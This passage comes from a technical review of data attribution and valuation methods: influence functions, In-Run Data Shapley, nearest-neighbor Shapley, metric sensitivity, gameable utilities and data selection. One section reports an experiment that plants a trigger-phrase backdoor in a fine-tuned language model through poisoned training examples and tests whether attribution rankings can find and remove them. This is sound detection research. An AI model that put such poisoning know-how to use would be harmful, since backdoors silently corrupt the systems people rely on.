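The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the curvature matrix of the training loss, and its inverse converts the pull into a shift of the optimum. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the test loss. A negative result means that $z$ helps on the test example. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so multiplying the rate by $-1/n$ approximates the leave-one-out value. In the three-label example, this gives 1 instead of 1.5 for label 7. The exact value is larger by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is close to 1 for large datasets.

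The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with an approximation that is always invertible, usually a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the resulting number exactly measures the effect of a change other than retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this change starts from the trained model and alters its loss on one example, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights and outputs. If the number differs from the effect of retraining, that does not necessarily make it a poor estimate of what it measures.

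### Skipping an example within one training run

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement in a single run instead. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a separate game among the examples in the current batch. If the weights at step $t$ are $w_t$ and the learning rate is $\eta_t$, the value of a subset is the drop in validation loss from an update that uses only that subset:

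$$v_t(S)=\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)-\ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z)\Big)$$

(The paper defines $v_t$ with the opposite sign.) An example's total credit is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. Because each step is small, its credit for one step is approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

An example gains credit when the update that reduces its own loss also reduces the validation loss. A more accurate version of the formula includes interactions between examples, so near-identical ones share credit. Neither version requires retraining or scoring tiny subsets, and both use the random choices made in the actual run.

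In this game, an example is absent for only one step at a time. The next step starts from the weights of the real run, which every example has already influenced. Wang and colleagues interpret the total across steps as the loss change if training had used only a subset of the data, but training on that subset generally wouldn't produce the same change. If an early example makes later ones more useful, the later ones get the credit for the improvement.

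The credits also depend on the length of training. In the table, the prediction moves from 0 to 4 in one step and stays there because the pulls from labels 1 and 7 cancel. Each further step still adds 1 to the credit for label 7 and subtracts 1 from the credit for label 1, so the difference between the credits grows even though the model stays the same. A falling learning rate limits this effect.

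Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The simpler formula added almost nothing to the training time, and the more accurate one roughly doubled it. About 16 percent of the texts had negative credit under the more accurate formula. When the researchers deleted the texts with negative credit and retrained the model, it reached a given test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. Using influence functions to choose which texts to delete also helped, but slightly less. These results show that the credits can identify unhelpful data, but they don't show that the sizes of the credits would be a fair basis for payment.

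The validation data must be available before training starts, unless someone saves intermediate versions of the model. The fast formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but many models use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, so the credits for a model trained with Adam describe updates the run did not make. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this mismatch.

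### A nearest-neighbor stand-in

Another way to avoid retraining is to replace the model with one that needs no training, such as a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a test case the most common label among the closest examples. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for all $N$ examples in time proportional to $N\log N$, and tested its algorithms on up to 10 million examples.

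The calculation is fast because an example can affect the prediction only when few closer examples are present. Suppose the classifier copies the label of the nearest example, and the three training examples, from nearest to farthest, have the right, wrong and right label for a test case. A correct prediction scores 1, and a wrong prediction or no prediction scores 0. The examples' credits, in the same order, are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The farthest example has no effect on the full classifier, and its credit comes entirely from scoring higher than no data. If having no data scored 0.5, its credit would be 1/6.

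*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) extends such calculations to numerical predictions from neighbors with different weights. All these values are exact for the nearest-neighbor model, but Wang and colleagues object that nobody knows how closely they match an example's contribution to a neural network. Using a nearest-neighbor model as a stand-in is most convincing when the final product is also a nearest-neighbor model.

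### Replacing the labels

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, bring an explicit baseline to training data. They keep every example in the dataset but replace its label $y_i$ with a baseline label $\bar y_i$, then move all the labels gradually back to their real values:

$$y_i(t)=(1-t)\,\bar y_i+t\,y_i,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

In principle, a new model is trained at every point on this path. The credit for example $i$ is

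$$I_i=-\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1}J_i(t)\,\frac{dy_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

Read from right to left, the integrand starts with the rate at which the label changes. $J_i$ converts that rate into a change in the example's pull on the parameters, $H^{-1}$ gives the shift of the optimum, and $G$ gives the effect on the test loss. The integral adds up these effects along the path. The credits sum to the difference in test loss between the model trained on the real labels and the model trained on the baseline labels. The method closely resembles integrated gradients, with labels in place of features.

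Yang and colleagues prove that influence functions are a special case with a hidden baseline. For squared error, the baseline label of each example is the model's own prediction for it. An example that the model fits perfectly already has its baseline label, so it gets no credit, like a feature at its baseline value. This is why reweighting gives label 4 no credit in the table. The same holds for any loss whose gradient is zero when the prediction is exactly right.

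They consider this result counterintuitive and illustrate it with a curve fitted to a few points. Removing one point leaves the curve unchanged because the neighboring points still determine its shape, so the removed point gets a score of zero even for predictions right beside it. That score is correct for someone who plans to delete only that point, but misleading for someone who wants to know which data supports the prediction, particularly with large networks that fit most of their training data closely.

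The new method still requires a choice of baseline labels. Setting them all to a constant or shuffling them would remove the information they contain, but Yang and colleagues avoid this because the path from such baselines to the real labels is long, which increases the approximation error. Instead, they adjust the trained model to do worse on the test case while still fitting the training data, and use its predictions on the training examples as the baseline labels. The baseline therefore depends on the test case. For a handwritten 4 that resembled a 9, they used one baseline to find the training images that supported the label 4 and another to find those that opposed it. The images that opposed it most strongly were all 9s that looked like 4s.

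The Integrated Influence paper tested its credits by training 5,000 models on random subsets of 5,000 digit images and checking how well each subset's summed credits predicted the test loss of the model trained on it. The rank correlation was 0.16 for Integrated Influence, 0.14 for the next best method and 0.10 for influence functions. Integrated Influence improves on the other methods, but all the correlations are low. The test also removes examples, while Integrated Influence relabels them, so the test doesn't directly measure the quantity that the method defines.

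### Changing one part of the question at a time

Data attribution methods often rank the same examples differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these methods measure different things, although researchers commonly blame approximation error for the disagreement. They define influence by three choices: the behavior to explain, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into an altered model.

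To separate the effects of these choices from approximation error, they used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Regularization gives this model a single optimum, so they could compute the effects of an intervention very accurately. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images. They then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

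| Choice changed | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behavior | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behavior | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and a tiny extra weight ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and a larger extra weight ($10^{-1}$) | 0.771 |
| Training process | One update and five updates | 0.957 |
| Training process | One update and re-optimization | 0.043 |

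The hard margin is the logit, or raw score, of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The soft margin is a smooth version that rises exactly when the loss falls, so the soft margin and the loss must produce the same ranking for any single test image.

The choice of training process caused the largest disagreement. A single update moves the parameters along the example's gradient, while re-optimization, which Li and colleagues calculated with the inverse Hessian, amplifies movement in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The rankings from the two processes were almost unrelated overall but shared 38 percent of their top 5 percent, far more than expected by chance. Even with all three choices fixed, approximation error made the approximate rankings differ more from the exact ones as the update or extra weight grew.

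A follow-up with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs, gave similar results for behavior and training process. For the intervention, however, the correlation with removal was near zero even at an extra weight of $10^{-3}$, compared with 0.914 for logistic regression. This is probably weak evidence about the intervention itself, because re-optimizing a network that has not fully converged can change its loss regardless of which example is altered.

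Li and colleagues then tested the choice of behavior on Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In one experiment, they gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They measured how well each ranking found the altered examples, using a score that is 1 for perfect detection and about 0.1 for random guessing. Across four attribution methods, rankings based on the answer's logit or margin scored 0.64 to 0.94 for wrong answers, while rankings based on the loss over the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the rankings based on explanation loss scored higher. One gradient-based method scored 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with answer margin.

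In a second experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor. They used 500 training examples to teach the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context with the right answer. The attack worked on 81 percent of triggered questions. They then ranked the training data with TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several points in training. They removed the top 500 examples and retrained the model.

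| Behavior explained | Detection score | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over the whole response | 0.481 | 56% |
| Loss over the explanation | 0.104 | 80% |
| Logit of the answer | 0.872 | 5% |
| Margin of the answer | 0.782 | 5% |

Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples also reduced the attack's success to 5 percent. Results for whole-response loss varied widely between the three training runs. The attribution method also mattered, because the three other gradient-based methods never scored above 0.23, whichever behavior they used. Scores were similarly low when Li and colleagues used questions without the trigger, or the correct answer as the target, with no gradient-based method scoring above 0.31. With Llama-3.1-8B, which learned the backdoor less well, TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.464, lower than the 0.626 scored by a simple similarity measure.

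The experimenters knew which examples they had altered, so they could see which behavior worked best. Someone investigating an unexplained fault lacks this information, though removing the suspected examples and retraining would still be a strong test. None of the experiments computed Shapley values, but a Shapley game for training data requires the same three choices, and averaging over subsets does not remove the need to make them.

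### The other data in the game

Even with all these choices fixed, an example's value depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its training data contains a certain fact. An example gets all the credit if it is the only one containing the fact, but only a tenth if nine others contain it too. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) notes that this dependence creates a privacy risk, because one person's published value can reveal something about other people's data.

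Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, remove the dependence on one particular dataset by averaging an example's Shapley values over many datasets drawn at random from a population. They prove that this average, the distributional Shapley value, changes little when the example or the population changes slightly. It can also value examples outside the original dataset. Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2020), in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, derive formulas for linear regression, binary classification and density estimation that speed up the calculation by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over datasets requires the analyst to choose the population and the size of the datasets.

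Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens to one owner's dataset as more owners join. They assume that the other owners are independent draws from one population and that the utility function depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. With $I$ owners, the value of owner $i$'s dataset is then approximately

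$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the dataset and $\bar n$ is the average size. The number $c_i$ measures how far the dataset's average features differ from the population's in a direction that improves the utility. It is positive for data that moves the pool in a useful direction and negative for data that moves it the other way. The same dataset can therefore have a positive value in one population and a negative value in another.

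For example, a dataset of twice the average size with $c_i=0.1$ is worth about 0.010 among 100 owners and 0.0015 among 1,000. As the values shrink, estimates must become more precise, or sampling error will be much larger than the values themselves. The approximation works best for unusual datasets. Its main terms average to zero across the population, so they show which owners get more or less than others. The total shared among them comes from smaller terms that the formula omits, including the contribution to the empty set.

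The assumptions exclude the effect of dataset size, although real models usually improve with more data. If utility depends only on the average features, ten examples are worth as much as ten million with the same averages. Tamine and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data that met their assumptions, and they acknowledge that it may not apply to models with complex training procedures.

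## How much do the performance measure and the weights change data values?

After deciding what it means to remove a training example, an analyst must still choose how to score the resulting models and how to weight the marginal contributions. These choices can affect data values even when they look like technical details. For example, replacing mean squared error with its square root never changes which of two regression models is better, but it can change which of two training examples is worth more.

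### An order-preserving change that reverses a ranking

Suppose an analyst trains a model on every subset of three examples, a, b and c, and then squares every score.

| Training subset | None | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Squared score | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1 |

Squaring the scores leaves the order of the models unchanged but reverses the order of the examples. With the original scores, example a has a Shapley value of 0.367, and b and c have 0.317 each. With the squared scores, a has 0.277, and b and c have 0.362 each.

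The reason is easiest to see from the difference between two examples' values. If a semivalue gives each coalition of size $k$ the weight $p_k$, then

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\left(p_{|S|}+p_{|S|+1}\right)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\right]$$

Each bracket compares $i$ and $j$ as additions to the same subset. Performance is 0.4 higher with $a$ than with $b$ when each is used alone, but 0.3 lower when each is added to $c$. The Shapley value gives each comparison a weight of one half, so $a$'s value is 0.05 higher than $b$'s. Squaring the performance scores changes the differences to 0.16 in favor of $a$ and 0.33 in favor of $b$, which makes $b$'s value 0.085 higher than $a$'s.

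If $i$ is at least as good an addition as $j$ to every subset of the other data, no bracket in the formula is negative, so $i$ cannot rank below $j$ under any semivalue or after any order-preserving change of score. The ranking can reverse only if $i$ is the better addition to some subsets and $j$ is the better addition to others.

Other weights give different results in the same game. In the last column below, a single example counts as too little data to train on, so it scores 0.

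| Value of a; value of b and of c | Original scores | Squared scores | Single examples score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.367; 0.317 | 0.277; 0.362 | 0.233; 0.383 |
| Banzhaf | 0.375; 0.325 | 0.248; 0.333 | 0.275; 0.425 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.3; 0.6 | 0.51; 0.84 | 0.3; 0.6 |

Leave-one-out keeps the same ranking throughout. It ranks two examples by comparing the score without one to the score without the other, and an order-preserving change to the scores cannot reverse that comparison. The values still change, from 0.3 to 0.51 for a, so the stable ranking doesn't help someone who uses the values to set payments.

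### Accuracy or F1?

Squaring doesn't change which model scores best, but switching between many common metrics can. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, while F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Either is a reasonable score for a classifier that tells cats from dogs.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared data values under different metrics on eight public datasets in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*. They used logistic regression with 100 training and 50 test cases per dataset, and reused the same random orders for every metric so that sampling noise would not cause the differences. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings. Log-loss, the third metric, penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and its sign is reversed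 so that higher is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
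| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On Credit, examples with high Shapley values under accuracy tend to have low ones under F1. Banzhaf weights remove most of this disagreement on Credit but increase it on Pol. Their advantage disappears when log-loss replaces F1. The Banzhaf correlation then never exceeds 0.38, and the Shapley correlation is higher on five of the eight datasets. An analyst who compared only accuracy and F1 would wrongly think the Shapley ranking on Breast was robust.

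A short calculation shows where accuracy and F1 part ways. Let $\lambda$ be the share of test cases that a model correctly labels positive, $\gamma$ the share it labels positive at all, and $\pi$ the share that really are positive. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\pi-\gamma+2\lambda,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\lambda}{\pi+\gamma}$$

If every model had the same $\gamma$, both metrics would rise linearly with $\lambda$ and rank the training examples identically. Tamine and colleagues tried to hold the rate of positive predictions constant by adjusting each model's cutoff, but the low correlations imply that it still varied on the test cases.

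They also changed the learning algorithm from logistic regression to a small neural network, with accuracy as the metric. They conclude that changing the algorithm matters less than changing the metric, but the evidence is mixed. On Titanic, Spearman's rank correlation between the Shapley rankings was 0.71 for the two algorithms and −0.20 for the two metrics, accuracy and F1. On Breast, it was 0.62 for the algorithms and 0.99 for the metrics. The two changes had similar effects on Heart and Wind.

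### Turning a change of metric into a rotation

To measure this sensitivity without testing every metric, Tamine and colleagues approximate each one by a weighted sum $\alpha_1\lambda+\alpha_2\gamma$, ignoring constants. By linearity, an example's value is then

$$\phi_i=\alpha_1\,\phi_i(\lambda)+\alpha_2\,\phi_i(\gamma)$$

Each example becomes a point in the plane with coordinates $\phi_i(\lambda)$ and $\phi_i(\gamma)$. This set of points is called the dataset's spatial signature. Each metric corresponds to a direction in the plane and ranks the examples by how far they lie along it, so changing the metric rotates the direction.

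Accuracy corresponds to the direction $(2,-1)$. F1 corresponds roughly to $(1,0)$, about 27 degrees away, although this approximation is reliable only for models that predict few positives. Two examples at $(3,4)$ and $(2,1)$ score 3 and 2 under F1 but 2 and 3 under accuracy, so their order reverses. If all the points lay on one line, rotating the direction would not change the ranking until the direction passed the perpendicular to that line, when the ranking would reverse completely.

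The robustness metric $R_p$ is the average rotation needed to swap $p$ pairs of examples, divided by its maximum of 45 degrees. With 100 examples there are 4,950 pairs, and 500 swaps lower Kendall's $\tau$ by about 0.2. On Credit, $R_{500}$ is 0.084 for Shapley values and 0.82 for Banzhaf values, so swapping 500 pairs takes an average rotation of about 4 degrees in the Shapley ranking and 37 degrees in the Banzhaf ranking. Calculating $R_p$ requires no further training once the analyst has the values for $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

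The same method applies when a developer combines two goals, such as a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness, and might later change the balance. On regression tasks, switching between mean squared error and mean absolute error had little effect on two datasets, where $R_{500}$ for Shapley values was 0.99, and a larger effect on a third, where it was 0.72.

$R_p$ averages over every direction, including those of metrics that reward mistakes, so it can mislead about a particular pair of metrics. On Pol, Banzhaf values have the higher $R_{500}$, 0.19 against 0.09, but the lower correlation between accuracy and F1. The two-dimensional picture also excludes log-loss, the metric for which Banzhaf weights did worst. (The paper's figures for how many of the top 50 examples accuracy and F1 share conflict with its correlations. On Breast, a correlation of 0.95 allows at most 11 of the 50 to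 differ, but the paper reports that more than half do.)

### What Banzhaf weights protect against

Banzhaf weights are the same for every subset, and most subsets contain about half the examples. With 100 training examples, subsets of 40 to 59 receive about 96 percent of the total weight, compared with 20 percent under Shapley weights. Subsets of fewer than ten receive almost no weight, compared with 10 percent under Shapley weights.

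Banzhaf weights are concentrated on middle-sized subsets, so they help when two metrics disagree mainly about very small or very large ones. On the Titanic dataset, Tamine and colleagues found that the marginal contributions to $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ were most closely aligned at middle sizes. On the Breast dataset, the contributions were well aligned at every size, so the choice of weights made little difference.

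*Data Banzhaf* (2022) gives a more general argument for these weights. Training is partly random, so the measured utility of each subset is noisy. The paper defines a semivalue's safety margin as how much noise it can tolerate before the order of two clearly different examples might reverse, and proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. Intuitively, noise does the most damage in the subsets with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. Leave-one-out is at the other extreme, because errors in just two scores can reverse the order of two examples.

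The theorem concerns the worst effect of a given amount of noise. Changing the metric can cause large, systematic changes in the scores of all subsets, which is why Banzhaf values still reverse in the squared-score example and differ so much between accuracy and log-loss.

### Choices that ordinary training leaves open

To calculate Shapley values for training data, an analyst must decide how the training procedure should handle very small subsets, such as five examples, which isn't necessary when training one model on all the data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. For these subsets, the analyst could switch to a regularized regression or assign the same score as for no data, and both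 choices are defensible. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

Diehl and Wilson tested this choice and two others on three classification and two regression tasks, using logistic regression and ridge regression.

| Open choice | Options they compared |
|---|---|
| How to score small subsets | Score subsets below a cutoff as no data, with cutoffs up to 10 percent of the dataset |
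| Which order-preserving scale to use | Mean squared error or its square root |
| How costly a false positive is | 100 settings, from 1 to 1.5 times the benefit of a true positive |

On a credit dataset, with payouts scaled to average 1, the choice of cutoff for small subsets alone could change the median training example's Shapley payout by about 5 units, and some payouts by up to 15. These figures are the gaps between an example's payouts under the most and least favorable cutoffs. A contributor who received an average payout under one cutoff might receive six times as much under another. The gaps cannot all occur together, because the payouts under each cutoff add up to the same fixed total. They would also look larger on any dataset where training on all the data barely improves on using none, because the average payout used as the unit is then very small.

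The median example's rank could also shift considerably under either Shapley or Banzhaf values, though each dataset had some examples with stable ranks. Banzhaf values were much more stable than Shapley values when only the treatment of small subsets changed, but about as unstable when the scale or the cost ratio changed.

People often use data values to delete the lowest-ranked 10 percent of a dataset. Between 2 and 5 percent of all examples were deleted under some options and kept under others. This is equal to a fifth to a half of the number deleted.

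A defender of data values could argue that the score should measure what the participants care about. On this view, if a model earns money, the utility is its profit, and squaring the profit would be a mistake, not an equally good alternative. Diehl and Wilson partly agree, and consider revenue models promising because they come closest to the original meaning of utility in game theory, the reward a coalition could obtain on its own. But the costs of errors are often uncertain, and someone still has to estimate what a model trained on a tenth of the data would have earned.

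### Searching for a favorable utility

An analyst who wants to favor a particular contributor can exploit this freedom. Diehl and Wilson call a set of utilities gameable if someone can find the one that most favors a chosen group with little more computation than an ordinary valuation takes. They prove that several natural sets are gameable, either exactly or to within a small error with high probability.

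The search takes little computation because most of the work is in training the models, and the analyst can rescore the same models in many ways. For the small-subset cutoff, the analyst only needs to store the average score at each subset size, with and without each example. Moving the cutoff replaces some of these averages with the score for no data, so the analyst can test every cutoff without training another model.

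The cost of a false positive is even easier to exploit. If $T$ and $F$ are a model's true and false positive rates and $r$ is the relative cost, the utility is $T-rF$. By linearity, the total value of a group $P$ is

$$\phi_P(T)-r\,\phi_P(F)$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so the best setting for the group is always at one end of the permitted range, and the analyst needs to compare only the two ends. Diehl and Wilson found that in random groups containing a tenth of the data, gains for some members did not simply cancel losses for others, so a biased analyst could favor a whole group.

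Publishing the chosen utility would not reveal the search behind it, because it would look as reasonable as the alternatives. Agreeing on the utility before anyone sees the values would prevent such a search. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreed specification procedures, recorded pipelines and industry-specific standards.

An honest analyst can use the same shortcuts to test how much the results depend on these choices. Varying the weights also takes little computation. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* explains that one sample of evaluated coalitions can be used to estimate many targets, so comparing Shapley with Banzhaf values can be done without new training runs. However, a sample designed for one set of weights may give less precise estimates for another.

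Leave-one-out gives a biased search fewer choices to exploit, because neither the small-subset cutoff nor an order-preserving change to the performance measure can alter its rankings. The rankings still depend on the test set and on the choice of metric, such as accuracy or F1.

### Do the highest-valued examples make the best training set?

Many researchers have chosen a smaller training set by keeping the examples with the highest data values. This has sometimes worked far better than random selection and sometimes no better. The opening game shows how the method can fail. Under the original scores, the two highest Shapley values belong to a and either b or c, but that pair scores 0.4, while b and c together score 0.7.

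Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this is a general problem. Without restrictions on the utility function, any rule that uses only the Shapley values to predict which of two subsets would train the better model does no better than guessing in the worst case. The theorem also covers Banzhaf and leave-one-out values, and it follows the same pattern as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on feature attributions.

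Their example has three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one scenario, each owner has data from a different source. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and owner 3 has data from C. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. In the first, any two owners together score 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 still score 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 score 1. A buyer with a budget for two datasets therefore cannot use the Shapley values alone to decide which pair to buy.

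Selection works much better when the data is of mixed quality. If replacing a mislabeled example with a clean one never makes a model worse, every clean example ranks at least as high as every mislabeled one. Wang and colleagues prove that keeping as many top-ranked examples as there are clean ones is then optimal. They also prove that Shapley selection is optimal at every size if the utility has the form

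$$v(S)=f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big)$$

where $f$ is increasing and each example has a fixed weight $w_i$. In such a game, the better of two examples is never the worse addition to any subset. This is also the condition that protects a ranking against order-preserving changes of score.

Experiments with logistic regression fit this account. On clean datasets, training on the examples with the highest Shapley values worked only slightly better than training on random subsets of the same size, and sometimes worse. After Wang and colleagues flipped many of the labels, selecting by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. They also fitted a function of the form above to the scores already computed for the Shapley estimates. Selection by Shapley value tended to work well when the fit was close, at least among versions of the same dataset with different amounts of label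 noise.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, have since proposed a way around the problem. Validation accuracy is an average over validation cases, so an example's Shapley value is also an average, over its separate values for getting each case right. Averaging hides whether two examples help with the same cases. Their method, NASH, keeps the separate values. For each validation case $v$, it adds up the values of the examples in a candidate subset $M$ to get a total $\hat u_v(M)$. It then looks for the subset of the required size that maximizes

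$$\sum_{v}-\exp\left(-\lambda\,\hat u_v(M)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Additional credit for a case counts for less when that case already has plenty. The algorithm builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the sum most.

In the second scenario with the data owners, owners 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for source A and 1/2 for source B, and owner 3 has a value of 1 for source C. The pair of owners 1 and 2 has totals of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, while the pair of owners 1 and 3 has 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Each set of totals adds up to 2, so ordinary Shapley selection ties the two pairs. NASH ranks owners 1 and 3 higher for any $\lambda$, because together they cover all three sources.

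The separate values require no extra training, since measuring accuracy already involves checking every case. Once the Shapley values were available, selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 validation cases took about 53 seconds.

The theory behind NASH assumes that an example either never hurts or never helps the prediction for a given case. On the Wind dataset, the median training example violated this assumption in 0.025 percent of its marginal contributions, and the highest rate was 0.16 percent. These low rates are weaker evidence for the assumption than they seem, because one example among 200 rarely changes a given prediction, and a contribution of zero cannot violate the assumption.

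Tian and colleagues tested NASH on tabular datasets with 200 training examples and on language datasets with 2,490 to 25,000. In their main experiments on data without added noise, NASH beat ordinary Shapley selection, random selection and the other methods tested at every subset size. Ordinary Shapley selection sometimes did worse than random selection. It improved as the researchers added label noise, but still did worse than NASH. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Weights that favor small subsets worked well for selecting a few examples, while weights that favor large subsets worked poorly at every size.

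The comparison measures accuracy on the same validation cases that guide the selection. This may favor NASH, which uses a separate value for each of those cases and so can overfit to them more easily. The results still support using the separate values to build a training set. They aren't relevant to how to pay contributors, because NASH chooses a subset without changing anyone's Shapley value.

### From small tables to large models

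Most of this evidence comes from experiments small enough to run on a laptop. Tamine and colleagues motivate their work with language models but tested only small models on at most 300 training examples. The largest model in the NASH experiments was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, which the researchers fine-tuned on a few thousand examples instead of training from scratch. They estimated its data values with a mathematical approximation to fine-tuning, because retraining it on thousands of subsets would have taken too much computation.

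The mathematical results hold for models of any size, but the measured shifts in rank and payout may not carry over to large models, partly because their developers rarely use the retraining game. In-Run Data Shapley, for example, does not retrain on subsets, so it has no small-subset cutoff to choose.

The choice of score still matters, as it did in the backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B in the last section. That experiment did not use Shapley values, but they would also depend on the score.

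Order-preserving changes can also affect a single-run method. Researchers report a language model's prediction error either as its average loss $\ell$ or as its perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, and the two always rank models identically. If In-Run Data Shapley scored each step by the drop in perplexity instead of the drop in loss, it would multiply the credit from that step by approximately $e^{\ell}$. This would increase the weight of a step taken when the loss is 6 by a factor of about 20 relative to a step taken when the loss is 3. Examples used early in training would gain credit relative to those used later, even though the training run and the final model would be the same.

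## Why do attributions disagree, and can the disagreement be resolved?

Two attributions of the same prediction can conflict because they measure different quantities, because of sampling error, or because they describe two different trained models. More computation reduces only the sampling error. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these the researchers allowed to vary.

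### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation tools at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they differed on which features ranked highest, on the order or sign of those features, or on the relative rank of two features such as salary and credit score.

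Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four count features that appear in the top $k$ of both explanations. One of these counts every such feature, and the other three count only those with a matching sign, a matching position, or both. The last two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by Spearman's rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

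They then applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news text and images:

- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input
- the plain gradient, or local slope
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients

The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of their top 11 words in the same positions. Moderate overlap among the top five COMPAS features is not evidence of real agreement, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random sets share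 71 percent on average.

Krishna and colleagues held the model and the input fixed, but not the specification. The earlier loan model, $f=2\cdot\text{income}-3\cdot\text{debt}$, shows how much this matters. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, four exact calculations give these scores:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | −9 |
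| Shapley, baseline (3, 1) | 4 | −6 |
| Shapley, baseline (7, 4) | −4 | 3 |

Debt scores higher than income under the gradient and the first Shapley baseline, but lower under the other two methods. The methods disagree even though the model is very simple and all the calculations are correct.

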